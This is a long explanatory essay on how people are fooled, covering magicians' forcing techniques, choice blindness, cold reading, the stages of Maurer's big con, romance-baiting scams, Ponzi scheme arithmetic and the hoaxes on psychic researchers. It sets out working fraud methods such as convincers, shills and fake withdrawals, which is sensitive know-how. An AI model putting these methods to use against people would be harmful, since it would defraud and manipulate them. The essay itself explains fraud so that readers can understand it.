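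The *placement force* is a simple decision force. Kuhn, Pailhès and Lan tested it on 60 students at Tsinghua University in Beijing in *Forcing you to experience wonder* (2020). The experimenter laid four cards face down in a row and asked each student to choose one and push it forward. The third card from the student's left is easy to reach with the right hand, and people tend to avoid the ends of a row. Sixty percent of the students chose that card, compared with the 25% expected if position made no difference. Among students who used their right hand, the figure was 66%. In 1894, the psychologist Alfred Binet wrote that conjurors exploit a kind of laziness in their spectators.

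Among the students who used their right hand, those who took the third card rated the freedom of their choice at 9.0 out of 10, not significantly different from the 8.6 given by the others. They were right that they could have taken another card, but they underestimated how predictable they were, guessing that 38% of people would make the same choice. They had partly noticed the bias, since their guess was above the 25% expected by chance. Some students also mentioned position when the experimenter asked how he could have predicted their choice, but those who had taken the forced card were no more likely to mention it than the rest.

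Other decision forces make one card easier to notice. A magician flips through a deck while the spectator silently chooses a card, and lets one card show slightly longer than the others. In an experiment by Shalom and colleagues (2013), about 45% of people chose that card. In another by Olson and colleagues (2015), a magician influenced the choice 98% of the time, and only 9% of participants noticed. The success rate evidently depends on who performs the method and how.

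The British illusionist Derren Brown created a force in which the spectator sees no cards. The performer asks someone to imagine a playing card and, while speaking, makes small gestures that suggest a diamond shape and the number three. The psychology blog MindBlog (2020) quotes a test of this method in which 18% of participants chose the three of diamonds, about nine times the rate expected by chance. Most did not notice the influence and reported that they had chosen freely and were in control. None of the 23 people in a comparison group without the gestures named that card, but a group that small might well have produced none by chance.

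Because this force works only 18% of the time, a magician needs another ending ready in case it fails. With that backup, the magician loses nothing by trying the force first, and when it works, the spectator sees something that looks like mind-reading.

### Free choices that change nothing

Discover's *Use the Force* describes an outcome force that needs only an imaginary clock. A person thinks of any hour, puts a finger on twelve, and moves it clockwise one hour for each letter in the chosen hour's name. Someone who chose seven would move five hours and land on five. The person then spells the hour where the finger landed, moving it the same way, and does this once more from the new hour. After three rounds, the finger is always on one o'clock.

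The names of the twelve hours have between three and six letters, so the first round can end only at three, four, five or six. "Three" has five letters and "four" has four, so a finger on either of them moves to eight. "Five" has four letters and "six" has three, so both lead to nine. The five letters of "eight" or the four letters of "nine" then take the finger to one. The person is free to choose any hour, but the choice affects only the route the finger takes to one.

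The *criss-cross force* makes a spectator think she has cut to a random card when the magician has determined which card she gets. She cuts the deck wherever she likes and puts the upper half on the table. The magician lays the other half across it, supposedly to mark the cut, and talks for a moment. Then he lifts the crossed half and gives her the card beneath it. This is the original top card of the deck, so the force works as long as she loses track of which half is which.

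Pailhès and Kuhn, in *The apparent action causation* (2020), used this force to study whether people can tell an action that affects an outcome from one that does not. Participants rated their control over the card at an average of 45, although the correct answer was zero, and did not realize that the experimenters had manipulated them. In an experiment with the placement force, the average was 82. The higher rating is reasonable because people in the placement force do determine which card they get, even if the layout influences them. Felt control may therefore partly follow actual control, though people greatly overestimate their control when they have none.

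### The magician's choice

In the *magician's choice*, or *equivoque*, the magician decides what a choice means after the spectator has made it. In the simplest case, two cards are on the table, and he wants her to end up with the left one. He asks her to touch a card. If she touches the left one, he gives it to her as the card she chose. If she touches the right one, he takes it away, leaving her with the left one. Both endings are acceptable because touching a card could mean either selecting it or discarding it.

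With four cards, the magician adds an earlier round in which the spectator touches two. If one of them is the target card, he keeps those two and removes the others. If not, he removes the two she touched. Either way, the target is one of the two cards left, and he can finish as before.

| First round: she touches two of four cards | Second round: she touches one of the two left | Card that remains |
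|---|---|---|
| Target is one of them, so he keeps both | Target, so he keeps it | Target |
| Target is one of them, so he keeps both | Other card, so he removes it | Target |
| Target is not one of them, so he removes both | Target, so he keeps it | Target |
| Target is not one of them, so he removes both | Other card, so he removes it | Target |

Anyone who saw all four routes would understand the trick at once, but each spectator sees only one. On two of the routes, the magician keeps what the spectator touches in one round and removes what she touches in the other. On the remaining two, he treats her choices the same way both times, so there is no inconsistency to notice.

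Pailhès and colleagues performed the four-card version in a university cafeteria, always forcing the three of diamonds, and analysed the answers of 97 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at 80, and the impact of their choices on the final card at 53. They were indeed free to touch the cards they wanted, but their choices had no impact on the final card. Nobody worked out the method. The inconsistent routes did not reduce the sense of impact.

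Pailhès and colleagues compare the missed inconsistency to the *Moses illusion*. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Listeners overlook small errors that fit the context, and ordinary conversation would be tiresome if they noticed every one. Knowing the subject gives limited protection, since history graduates also miss such errors in questions about history.

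In a second experiment, 50 people went through the procedure three times in a row. Their sense of impact did not fall and again nobody worked out the method, although they felt less free with each round. But they did not look at the card until the end, so they could not see that they had received the same one each time. A magician who revealed it after every round would take a much greater risk.

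A third experiment replaced the cards with four holiday destinations and always forced Paris. About half of the 84 participants experienced the equivoque. The experimenter told the others in advance that they would get Paris, then had them touch destinations anyway. The equivoque group rated their impact at 62, compared with 44 for the others. The rating of 44 is surprisingly high. Participants apparently give middling answers to this question even when the correct answer is zero, so the difference of about 18 points measures the illusion better than the rating of 62 does.

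Inconsistency seemed to matter more with the destinations. Equivoque participants rated how far they agreed that they had chosen the destination themselves, and the average was 75 on consistent routes and 45 on inconsistent ones. But the consistent routes included people who had touched Paris in both rounds and had probably wanted it all along, so the magician's consistency may not explain the whole difference.

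### Defending a choice one did not make

Equivoque is carried out in full view, but Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a hidden switch in the 2005 experiment that introduced *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that an outcome differs from one's own choice. Participants saw photographs of two faces, pointed to the one they found more attractive, and then explained their choice with the photograph in front of them. In some rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected.

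Participants detected only about a quarter of these switches, even counting the ones they mentioned after the experiment. In the other cases, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down moments earlier. Some praised details that only the substituted face had, so those details cannot have been why they chose the original. Rensink and Kuhn think a physical object helps the deception because people can imagine few ways for it to change, whereas an image on a screen can easily be replaced.

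The same group later found similar results outside the laboratory. Shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas, and then sampled their favourite again, detected no more than a third of the switches. When the experimenters altered Swedish voters' answers to a political questionnaire, the voters noticed about a fifth of the changes. Most accepted the political position that the altered answers implied.

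It is less clear whether people come to prefer what they wrongly think they chose. People tended to pick the face they had originally rejected when Johansson and colleagues (2014) gave them the same pairs of faces again. But in Pailhès and colleagues' experiment, people who had received Paris through the equivoque liked it no more than those who had simply been given it. Within the equivoque group, those who felt they had chosen Paris liked it more, but this correlation was no longer significant without the people who had touched Paris both times.

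Pailhès and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflicting results. The first is that participants in the choice blindness experiments state a preference, whereas those in the equivoque experiments only touch an item. The second is that the choice blindness participants have to justify their supposed choice before rating it, and inventing reasons may change their preference. An experiment that varied only whether participants were asked for reasons could test the second explanation.

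People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that participants rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action. Participants were very confident in these false rejections, which changed their later preferences. People seem to identify a choice both by what they did to make it and by what they received.

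### Cold reading

*Cold reading* is a method by which a fortune-teller or stage psychic appears to know private facts about a stranger. The performer starts with statements that are true of nearly everyone, and with guesses based on the stranger's age, clothes and manner. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer showed that people can mistake such general statements for accurate descriptions of themselves. He gave each of his students what looked like an individual personality assessment, but every student received the same text. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

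The reader then uses the sitter's reactions to make his guesses more specific. He continues if she nods or eagerly corrects him, and changes the subject if she looks blank. If he mentions a loss in the family and she replies that her father died in the spring, he can return to her father later as if he had sensed it. His accurate remarks are also easier for her to remember than his misses, because they mean something to her. Afterwards she may credit him with facts she supplied herself.

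Clients' feedback can fool the palm reader too. Ray Hyman, a psychologist who read palms when he was young, came to believe in palmistry because his clients so often confirmed what he told them. He then told clients the opposite of what their palms supposedly meant, and they were just as impressed. His clients' agreement had taught him how to give a convincing reading, but he mistook it for evidence that palmistry worked.

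### What people know about their own judgments

In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among identical pairs of stockings. The position of the stockings affected the choices, but people did not give it as a reason. The same thing happens with forcing. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe an experiment in which people whose choice had been steered gave explanations that felt genuine to them but did not match how they had come to choose.

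People can even forget being told explicitly that they have no choice. Pailhès and colleagues told 44 participants that they were going to have Paris, and 11 did not remember this afterwards. On average, those 11 rated their agreement that they had chosen the destination themselves at 64 out of 100, slightly higher than the group that had experienced the equivoque. Only one of the 11 had touched Paris in the last round. The written prediction they opened at the end read "You will choose Paris", which may have helped to create the false memory.

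Experts can be wrong about their own thinking in much the same way. Thomas and colleagues describe experiments in which chess masters looked for the shortest route to checkmate. Most found a familiar five-move solution and missed a shorter one, which they could find easily when the familiar solution was unavailable. They said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the familiar solution.

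People who have been fooled also tend to overestimate their ability to notice a trick. Johansson and Hall asked participants who had missed every switch whether they would notice if somebody swapped their choices, and most said they would. People who detect a trick can misjudge others. In the experiment by Ortega and colleagues, viewers who had discovered a method thought other people were more likely to discover it as well.

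Confidence is some guide to whether an answer is right. Danek and colleagues had people watch films of magic tricks repeatedly and try to work out the methods. Solutions that came in a flash of insight were more often correct than those reached step by step, and people were more confident in them. But how well confidence tracks accuracy changes with age. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that older children explained a vanishing trick more plausibly than younger ones, yet were less confident. Confidence rose again in adulthood, and both young children and older adults were relatively overconfident in wrong explanations.

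Viewers can test a theory about a filmed trick by watching it again, but people explaining their own choices have no recording of the decision to check. An invented reason can seem as convincing to them as the real one.

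## How a long con is built

A long con has to withstand weeks of scrutiny, compared with a few seconds for a coin vanish. The mark has time to go home and look for the catch, so con men need evidence that still looks sound when he thinks it over.

The classic account of how a long con is built is David Maurer's *The Big Con* (1940). Maurer, an American linguist, interviewed confidence men about their slang and described swindles that flourished in the first decades of the twentieth century. A short con took whatever money the mark was carrying, while a big con sent him home for more. Maurer changed names and some details to protect people. His informants had every reason to make their work sound clever, so the book is better evidence of how the con worked than of how often it succeeded.

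### The stages of the big con

The gang's *roper* looks for well-to-do strangers on trains and in hotels. The mark assumes the roper is just an agreeable fellow traveller, which would be true of nearly anyone else he met this way. Luc Sante, in his introduction to Maurer's book, adds that in those years a man could hear of a good investment by chatting to somebody on a train.

Once the mark believes the roper is honest, the roper takes him to meet the *inside man*, who runs the rest of the swindle. The mark has now met two people whose accounts agree, which in ordinary life is some evidence that what they say is true.

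The inside man then tells the mark the *tale*, which describes a dishonest scheme that supposedly cannot lose. biblio-excerptise's *The American Confidence Man*, a reader's notes on a later edition of the book, outlines one version, called the wire. A disgruntled telegraph manager offers to delay horse race results for a few minutes so that his friends can bet on a horse that has already won. The mark infers that this removes the usual risk of betting, and he would be right if the story were true.

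The tale also has to explain why anybody would share a sure profit with a stranger. In an older swindle built around a boxing match, the roper posed as the ill-treated secretary of a rich sportsman. He said he had arranged for his employer's fighter to lose, but needed a partner with money because he could not bet against his employer himself. Because such schemes were illegal, their secrecy seemed natural, and the mark had a reason not to ask a banker or a policeman about them.

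The next step is the *convincer*, an early win of real money that the con men allow the mark as false evidence that the scheme works. The mark bets as the inside man tells him to, the horse wins, and the cashier pays. *The Big Con* (2023), a summary of Maurer's book of the same name, gives $500 as an example of a first win and describes the mark seeing other customers leave with thousands.

The win is good evidence against some of the mark's doubts. A fool with a bad tip would probably have lost the bet, and a petty thief would have kept the money. But a swindler who expected a much larger sum later would pay up just as a genuine conspirator would, so the mark cannot tell from the win which of the two he is dealing with. The win also costs the gang little compared with what it can take. Maurer mentions a mark who lost $50,000 on a rigged contest in the early 1900s. A gang could pay $500 to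 each of a hundred marks and break even if only one of them came back and lost that much.

The con men find out how much money the mark can raise and send him home to get it, a stage they called the *send*. He may be away for days or weeks. Letting him go makes them seem honest, since a thief would hardly let him leave with his winnings. Yet he can learn little about the scheme at home, because the betting room is in another city and he has to keep the plan secret. According to the summary, marks invariably returned. That is hard to believe, and con men would not have thought the marks who stayed home worth talking about.

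Buck Boatwright, who ran rigged fights in Missouri and Kansas around 1900, gave marks an extra push before the send by involving them in a theft. His roper secretly took several hundred dollars from the supposed millionaire's satchel and gave the money to the mark to bet with, before the mark had risked any of his own.

When the mark returns, he stakes everything on one race and loses because of an apparent mistake. The roper and the inside man have planned a misunderstanding that leads him to back the wrong horse, and they then quarrel violently over whose fault it was. The mark reasonably concludes that a sound scheme failed by accident, since it worked the first time and both men look furious. The quarrel is a false solution of the kind magicians plant. Sante says some marks never discovered that they had met swindlers.

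The last step, which con men called the *blow-off*, is to get rid of the mark quietly. In the boxing swindle, the sportsman's fighter was supposed to go down in the tenth round. Instead, the fighter the mark had backed fell in the sixth, with blood spurting from his mouth, and a "doctor" with a stethoscope pronounced him dead. Because prizefighting was illegal in most states, the mark believed the police might arrest him as an accessory to manslaughter, so he was as eager as the con men to leave town.

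Con men also bribed the police in advance. According to Maurer, con men and police agreed that about 90% of victims never complained, but nobody had counted, and both groups had reason to be biased.

### A room full of accomplices

Much of the evidence that persuaded a mark came from the *big store*, a fake betting room or broker's office. Maurer traces it to Ben Marks, who played three-card monte on the streets of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in the late 1860s. Marks opened a shop with attractive goods in the window at a dollar each and monte games inside. Customers came for the bargains and lost their money at cards, while the goods stayed where they were. (One imitator in Chicago found that he earned more by selling the goods, and his shop grew into a department store.)

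By the early twentieth century, the store might have carpets, a manager and several dozen customers, all played by con men. The crew took it down after each mark. In Denver, according to *Ace of Spades*, the manager held classes for newcomers, and a fixer who bribed the city's officials decided when the store opened in spring and closed in autumn.

Boatwright's store had a safe with a second door at the back. The mark watched bundles of banknotes go in at the front. An assistant in the next room took them out and passed them to another *shill*, an accomplice posing as a customer. The shill bet the same money again, so a modest sum could look like a fortune.

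In a real betting room, a crowd of calm customers is good evidence that the place is honest. If each stranger had an even chance of overlooking that a room was rigged, ten strangers judging independently would all overlook it only about once in a thousand times. But a mark inside the room can't distinguish them from ten people hired by the same person, whose calm is certain and therefore no evidence of honesty.

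Street monte still works this way. Paul Wilson, a conjuror and expert on cheating, researched it for a television series about scams, which he later analysed with the computer scientist Frank Stajano. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) reports that nearly all the other players are shills and that the dealer accepts a mark's bet only if it will lose. If the mark picks the right card, a shill outbids him and the dealer takes the larger bet. The game is staged, so knowing the sleight that switches the cards doesn't help a mark win, though some people think it will.

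### Cooling the mark out

A mark who had lost his savings might go to the police or chase the con men, so they sometimes left one of the gang behind to calm him down. They called this *cooling the mark out*. In *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the practice as a model for how people adjust to failure of any kind. He thought the lost money explained only part of the mark's anger. By joining what seemed a sure thing, the mark has committed himself to the belief that he is shrewd, and in doing so he has dropped the excuses that used to protect him from failure. He then learns from the loss that he is easy to fool.

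The cooler gives the mark a view of events that he can accept. He may let the mark rage until the anger fades. He may stall by suggesting that the money is perhaps not lost, which gives the mark time to get used to the idea that it is. Or the two may reach an unspoken bargain in which the mark keeps quiet and nobody else learns that he was a fool. Goffman notes that the cooler has to befriend the mark beforehand so that he has a reason to stay around afterwards.

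Stajano and Wilson (2009) describe a small modern example, a currency swindle that Wilson's television team recreated in Ibiza. One hustler poses as another tourist and appears to lose as much as the marks do. He then talks them out of going to the police by warning that a criminal gang might retaliate. The hustlers also keep the loss small enough that the marks can bear to walk away.

Goffman's essay helps to explain why humiliation, as well as fear of the law, kept victims of the big con quiet. Embarrassment can silence even a mark who has broken no law. However, the essay contains no interviews or figures, and much of it is about restaurants, employers and rejected suitors.

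### The same con by text message

Romance-baiting is a long con in which swindlers build intimacy with a victim by text message and then sell them a fake investment. Its other name, pig butchering, compares the victim to a pig fattened before slaughter. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams, cites an FBI figure of over $5.8 billion in losses for 2024.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Low-level workers made up 115 of them, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 held more senior roles, such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer. The interviewers found participants partly through charities and survivors' networks, so the sample leans towards workers who got out. The paper divides the scam into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker.

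In the Hook, workers send "wrong number" texts or write from dating profiles. They ask recipients about their jobs, families and investments, and drop anyone unpromising. To the recipient, the sender seems to be a friendly stranger who has made a common mistake.

In the Line, the worker follows a script and writes to the target often for weeks or months. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry and occasionally made small investments. The bosses chose that industry because most men would not ask about its details, and because a woman with her own income would not seem to be after theirs. Her target could reasonably infer that she liked him, since few people would give a stranger so much time just to steal from him. But a worker handles dozens of conversations at once, so each one takes little of the worker's time. If the target asks for a video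 call, the operation may use a stand-in or face-swapping software.

Senior staff take over from the Sinker and bring the victim to a fraudulent investment site. He makes a small profit on a small sum, and can often withdraw real money. The operators then press him to invest more right away. When he next tries to withdraw, he faces invented fees, a frozen account or a "system error", and has to pay to proceed. According to *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024), the site or the profiles go offline for good after the large transfers.

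In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 13%, about 40 people, handled the Sinker as well as strategy, money laundering and technology. Insiders explained that the Sinker, the last stage, is short and that a mistake there can waste weeks of work. The big con divided its labour similarly between the roper and the inside man. The workers who build trust are often victims themselves. Their bosses threaten them with violence if they miss quotas and keep them in debt with absurd charges, including one for "breathing seaside air".

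The website has replaced the big store. Maurer's con men needed rooms, furniture and dozens of actors for each mark, whereas one trafficking victim had heard that a copy of a trading site, with its source code, cost a little over $200. A victim can also transfer his savings from home, which removes the send, the journey to fetch the money that once gave him time to change his mind.

Long cons still use an early payment to win the victim's trust. A careful investor knows that a website can display any balance, so he may insist on withdrawing some money to his own bank account before he risks more, as a sceptical friend might well advise. The operators let the withdrawal go through, and he takes it as proof that the investment is real.

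The invented fees partly replace the cooler, because the victim can still hope that one more payment will release the money. Afterwards, though, the operators have little reason to console a victim who cannot find them. Goffman warned that a mark who cannot absorb his loss may attempt suicide. *Anansi* reports that 64 victims had been referred to an FBI specialist for suicide intervention by July 2025.

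From late 2024, the interviewers also asked about artificial intelligence. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. Cost was the main barrier to wider use of AI, since trafficked labour was still cheaper. However, an experiment by the same team suggests that an AI system can win at least as much trust as a human operator.

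### Seven principles, tested on two cons

Stajano and Wilson explain the scams they studied with seven principles of human behaviour. Their material comes from *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series in which Wilson and two colleagues played hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people, filmed them secretly and then gave the money back. The footage can't be used to measure how often a scam succeeds, because at least one failed attempt was left out. When a woman who worked with the police to help fraud victims refused to give the hustlers her details, the producer cut her from the episode.

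| Principle | Maurer's big con | Romance-baiting |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction: people absorbed in what they want overlook threats | Strong: the mark thinks about his winnings | Strong: the victim thinks about the relationship and the rising balance |
| Social compliance: people do not question authority | Weak: the inside man has inside knowledge, not official power | Weak: the operator acts as a financial mentor |
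| Herd: people relax when others seem to share the risk | Strong: a whole room places bets | Usually weak, though some scammers add targets to group chats |
| Dishonesty: people who think they have broken the law stay quiet | Strong: the scheme is a fraud on somebody else | Mostly absent: the investment looks legal |
| Kindness: people like to help | Slight: the roper may need help against a bad employer | Slight: a polite person answers a wrong number |
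| Need and greed: people are easy to steer once others know what they want | Strong: money | Strong: money and companionship |
| Time: people reason less when hurried | Only at the final bet | Only once the operators press for larger sums |

Both cons use distraction and desire, but they differ most in whether they depend on the victim's dishonesty. Maurer believed that a confidence man prospers only because his victim is dishonest, and he endorsed the old maxim "You can't cheat an honest man". That may be true of the games he studied, but it is not true of romance-baiting, in which the victim thinks he is making an ordinary investment, or of a scam from the television series in which a woman asks passers-by to change her tyre and then drives off in their car.

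Time pressure also explains only part of a long con's success. It may lead someone to make a bad bet, but a mark who spent a week at home collecting his savings had plenty of time to think.

Stajano and Wilson's list leaves out commitment and consistency, the tendency to act in line with what one has already done, which is one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence. Both long cons seem to depend on it, since the mark takes several small steps before the large one. Stajano and Wilson drew their seven principles mostly from short cons, and the programme compressed scams that would normally take days or weeks. They also say that their choice of principles matters less than the existence of some small set of patterns.

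None of the seven quite covers false evidence. In another scam from the series, a hustler posing as a policeman gives a barman a pen that supposedly writes green on genuine banknotes and grey on forgeries. It is an ordinary green marker. When a customer later hands over three forged £20 notes, the barman tests each one and accepts them all. He was wrong to trust the policeman, a case of social compliance, but then he did what a careful person should do. The hustlers controlled the test, as the operators of a long con do when they let the mark win a bet or make a withdrawal.

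### The arithmetic of a Ponzi scheme

A *Ponzi scheme* is a fraud that pays investors out of deposits instead of profits, so the investors themselves pay for the convincer, which the gang paid for in the big con.

Suppose a scheme promises 10% a week, takes $1,000 from an investor and invests nothing. It can pay him $100 a week for ten weeks out of his own deposit. An honest fund with that return would make the same payments, so he cannot tell from them where the money comes from. The deposit lasts longer if the promised return is lower. *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes* (Artzrouni, 2009) gives 10% as the return offered by the financier Bernard Madoff. If that is an annual rate, a deposit could cover the payments for ten years.

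Now suppose that ten new investors join every week with $1,000 each, and that payments start the week after an investor joins. The scheme takes in $10,000 a week, but its payments rise by $1,000 every week because it has ten more people to pay. After *n* weeks, its cash in dollars is

10,000 × [*n* − 0.05 × *n*(*n* − 1)].

The scheme's cash balance peaks at $55,000 after ten weeks, stays there for another week, and falls to zero in week 21. In week 22, the scheme owes $21,000 and takes in $10,000. By then, everyone who joined in the first ten weeks has made a profit and can honestly recommend it. Those who joined in week 11 have broken even, and everyone who joined later has lost money.

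Investors who are pleased with their returns may leave them in the scheme. The operator then doesn't have to pay those returns out, but the investors' balances compound. The table compares withdrawing returns with leaving them in, assuming the operator steals nothing while the scheme is running.

| Week | Total deposited | Cash left if investors take every payment | Promised balances if they reinvest every payment |
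|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 11 | $110,000 | $55,000 | $185,000 |
| 21 | $210,000 | $0 | $640,000 |
| 52 | $520,000 | None since week 21 | $14.1 million |

With full reinvestment, the scheme still has all its deposits after a year and has never missed a payment. But the investors believe they own about 27 times that amount. If the owners of 4% of the promised balances asked for their money, the scheme could not pay them.

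Faster recruitment postpones the collapse. If investors take their payments, total deposits have to grow by 10% a week for new money to cover the payments. A scheme that began with ten equal investors would need about 1,400 after a year, 200,000 after two and 4 billion after four. *From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics* (Parodi, 2026) compares this steady growth with models in which recruitment slows, including one based on the spread of an epidemic.

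Artzrouni treats the problem more generally. If *S* is the cash in the fund at time *t*, it changes at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *r*ₙ*S* + *s*(*t*) − *W*(*t*),

where *r*ₙ is the return the fund really earns, *s*(*t*) is the flow of new deposits and *W*(*t*) is the flow of withdrawals. Investors withdraw a share of what the fund has promised them, so *W*(*t*) depends on the promised return and not on *r*ₙ. If deposits grow more slowly than the promised return, the fund eventually runs out, unless in some cases the manager props it up with enough money of his own. If they grow faster, it can survive for as long as that lasts, provided the initial deposits were not too large. Low withdrawals are no cure, because the money that investors leave in keeps adding to what the fund owes.

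Charles Ponzi, for whom the Ponzi scheme is named, promised investors in Boston a 100% profit in 90 days. He claimed to make it by trading postal reply coupons, which people could in theory buy in one country and resell at a profit in another. Between December 26, 1919, and July 26, 1920, he collected about $10 million, including $200,000 on the last day.

Artzrouni fits a curve to those two totals, which is a rough method. The fit implies that daily deposits were doubling about every five weeks, while the promised balances took 90 days to double, so deposits were still growing faster than the promised balances when the scheme ended. He calculates that if Ponzi had stayed in business and deposits had levelled off at $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year, the fund would have been empty about nine months later.

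## How scientists and auditors were fooled

Most victims of the long con had no training in fraud and no right to inspect anybody's books. Scientists and auditors have also been fooled, though they should be much harder to fool because they test claims for a living and can demand experiments and records. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, eminent scientists who investigated psychics often wrongly assumed that intelligence, experimental skill and care against cheating would guarantee a fair test.

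### Davey's slate-writing

In Victorian London, some spirit mediums specialized in *slate-writing*. The medium and a sitter held a school slate against the underside of a table, with a crumb of pencil on it, and a message appeared, supposedly from the spirits. S. J. Davey, who had become interested in spiritualism after a friend's death, sat with the medium William Eglinton in 1884 and published favourable reports. The next year a companion told Davey that he had seen Eglinton imitating the sound of writing. Davey bought some conjurors' secrets and practised them on acquaintances. They described his performances as emphatically as he had described Eglinton's, and nearly everything they said was wrong.

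In 1886 Davey began to ask his sitters for written reports. He performed without a fee, often under a false name. He urged sitters to treat him as a conjuror and take every precaution, but he usually left them to decide how the writing had appeared. Once he had their reports, he told them it was all trickery. Richard Hodgson, an investigator for the Society for Psychical Research, sat in on several séances and noted what really happened. The reports were published in 1887 with corrections by Davey and Hodgson. By Davey's account, none of the detailed reports was accurate throughout, and hardly any were right on all the important points.

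The sitters wrote a good deal about their precautions but left out the dull moments in between, when Davey carried out his tricks. One sitter, Legge, described a slate that went under the table and came out with writing on it. Hodgson's notes show that it had first come out blank, and that Davey used the moment when he put it back by himself. Another sitter, Rait, brought his own slates, but Davey had to add to Rait's report that one of them had lain unguarded on the table for about a minute. Rait also wrote that an answer came immediately, when it had taken about four minutes, and took credit for a change in the experiment that Davey had suggested. Readers could not have worked out the method from Rait's report because it left out the facts they needed.

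A sitter named Padshah hoped to see his first name, Boorzu, which he believed nobody else in the room knew. Davey scrawled "Books" to suggest an experiment with a book, and Padshah read it as his name. Padshah was also sure that nothing had drawn his attention from a locked slate. After Hodgson told him the writing was a trick, he recalled the moment when he had lost sight of the slate. Two months later he had forgotten that moment and suspected a different one, when he had actually been carrying the slate.

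More care did not always help. Hodgson thought Legge attended so closely to some precautions that he neglected others. Not all the errors made the trick look better. One young woman took a slate with her to the bookcase, a sensible precaution, but forgot to report it.

Davey also held a séance in the dark. *Is believing seeing?* in The Skeptic describes how a friend named Munro crept into the room and played the spirits, using a mask and luminous paint for one of them. To exit, he stood on the back of Davey's chair, raised a light above his head and put it out near the ceiling. Guests wrote elaborate accounts of spirits performing impossible feats.

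Conjurors did no better than other sitters unless they knew this kind of trick. In September 1886, a professional conjuror whose own act exposed spiritualist frauds sat with Davey and signed a statement that he could not explain what he saw by trickery. The American magician Harry Kellar had said much the same about Eglinton in 1882, but he later studied slate-writing and changed his mind. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick knew he was watching a conjuror, but he was so satisfied with his own mistaken theory of how Davey had got into a locked slate that the real method never occurred to him.

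The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace took Davey's success as evidence of real psychic powers, even though Davey had already confessed to trickery. According to an index published by the Society for Psychical Research, Wallace argued that Davey must have been a medium as well as a clever conjuror.

Davey's séances show that honest and intelligent witnesses can describe a trick in a way that seems to rule out trickery, which Eglinton's defenders had denied. They do not show how often such tricks fool people. Davey had no comparison group, and a slate-writer who feared detection could produce nothing that evening. He found that an occasional blank sitting even helped, because it made the successes look more mysterious.

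### Project Alpha

In 1979 James S. McDonnell, chairman of the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic phenomena, according to *Project Alpha* in The Skeptic's Dictionary. Its director, the physicist Peter Phillips, was interested in the metal-bending that the performer Uri Geller had made famous. Two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, suggested a hoax to the magician and prominent sceptic James Randi, who sent them to the laboratory to pose as psychics.

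Randi had also offered the laboratory his help. In his 1983 account of the hoax, he wrote that he had sent Phillips a list of eleven precautions before the tests began. For example, he advised Phillips not to let the subjects change the procedure, and not to put several objects in front of them at once. He also told Shaw and Edwards to admit everything if anybody asked them directly whether they were cheating, but by his account nobody asked.

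Most of the methods were simple. The staff weighed and measured spoons before and after a session and identified them by removable labels. According to IFLScience's *Project Alpha*, the two only had to swap the labels on two spoons to make both seem to have changed. A permanent mark on each spoon would have prevented this. In another test, by Randi's account, the staff put drawings in envelopes, stapled them shut and left the subjects alone with them. The subjects took out the staples, looked inside and put the staples back through the same holes.

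One night they broke into the laboratory. In *Macro-PK, Real and Fraudulent*, Phillips writes that they bent some metal but otherwise left everything as they had found it, and that Edwards scrubbed a footprint off the wall. Phillips mentions this to defend their manners, but the break-in also shows that the laboratory could not rely on objects left unguarded overnight.

In August 1981, Phillips and his colleague Mark Shafer presented a short paper on the two "psychic metal-benders" at a convention of parapsychologists. It reported apparent *psychokinesis*, the movement or bending of objects by the mind. By then Randi had warned Phillips that he might be dealing with tricksters. In Phillips and Storm's *The Project Alpha Papers* (2015), an archive of articles about the hoax, Phillips explains that he and Shafer added words such as "apparently" after talking to Randi. They also showed a tape,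 which opened by stating that they did not claim the events were genuine and wanted advice. Experienced parapsychologists were sceptical.

That summer the laboratory adopted Randi's advice. Michael Thalbourne, who joined as principal researcher late in 1981, ran new experiments under strict controls. Shaw and Edwards produced no psychic effects, and the laboratory stopped working with them in 1982. The Skeptic's Dictionary says the two fooled scientists for four years and through more than 160 hours of experiments. Those figures seem to fit the length of the whole project better than the time the staff believed in the pair.

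The controls probably worked, but the results cannot prove it. Shaw and Edwards may have been able to cheat at some risk and decided not to, like a slate-writing medium who chooses to produce nothing at a sitting. Either way, the laboratory no longer had false evidence to report.

The staff had also heard a rumour of the hoax. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi overheard a conversation about it and told two parapsychologists, one of whom passed the news to the laboratory without saying where it came from. The staff treated it as hearsay. If Randi's account of his instructions is right, asking the two young men directly might have settled the matter.

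Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference on January 28, 1983. A government memo in the CIA's files then considered whether the scandal reflected on the Defense Department's own psychic research, which SRI International was conducting under contract. The memo concluded that SRI differed considerably from the St. Louis laboratory and that the publicity should not affect the project. That may have been true, but a list of differences was weaker evidence than an unannounced test by conjurors would have been.

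### The researchers' objections

Phillips accepts that Shaw and Edwards deceived his staff but objects to how people have told the story. He had meant to let the subjects show freely what they could do and to tighten the conditions later. Martin Gardner, a mathematics writer and well-known sceptic, thought an experimenter should suspect deceit from the start and use hidden cameras. Phillips replied that secret filming would have got him into trouble with the university committee that protects the subjects of experiments.

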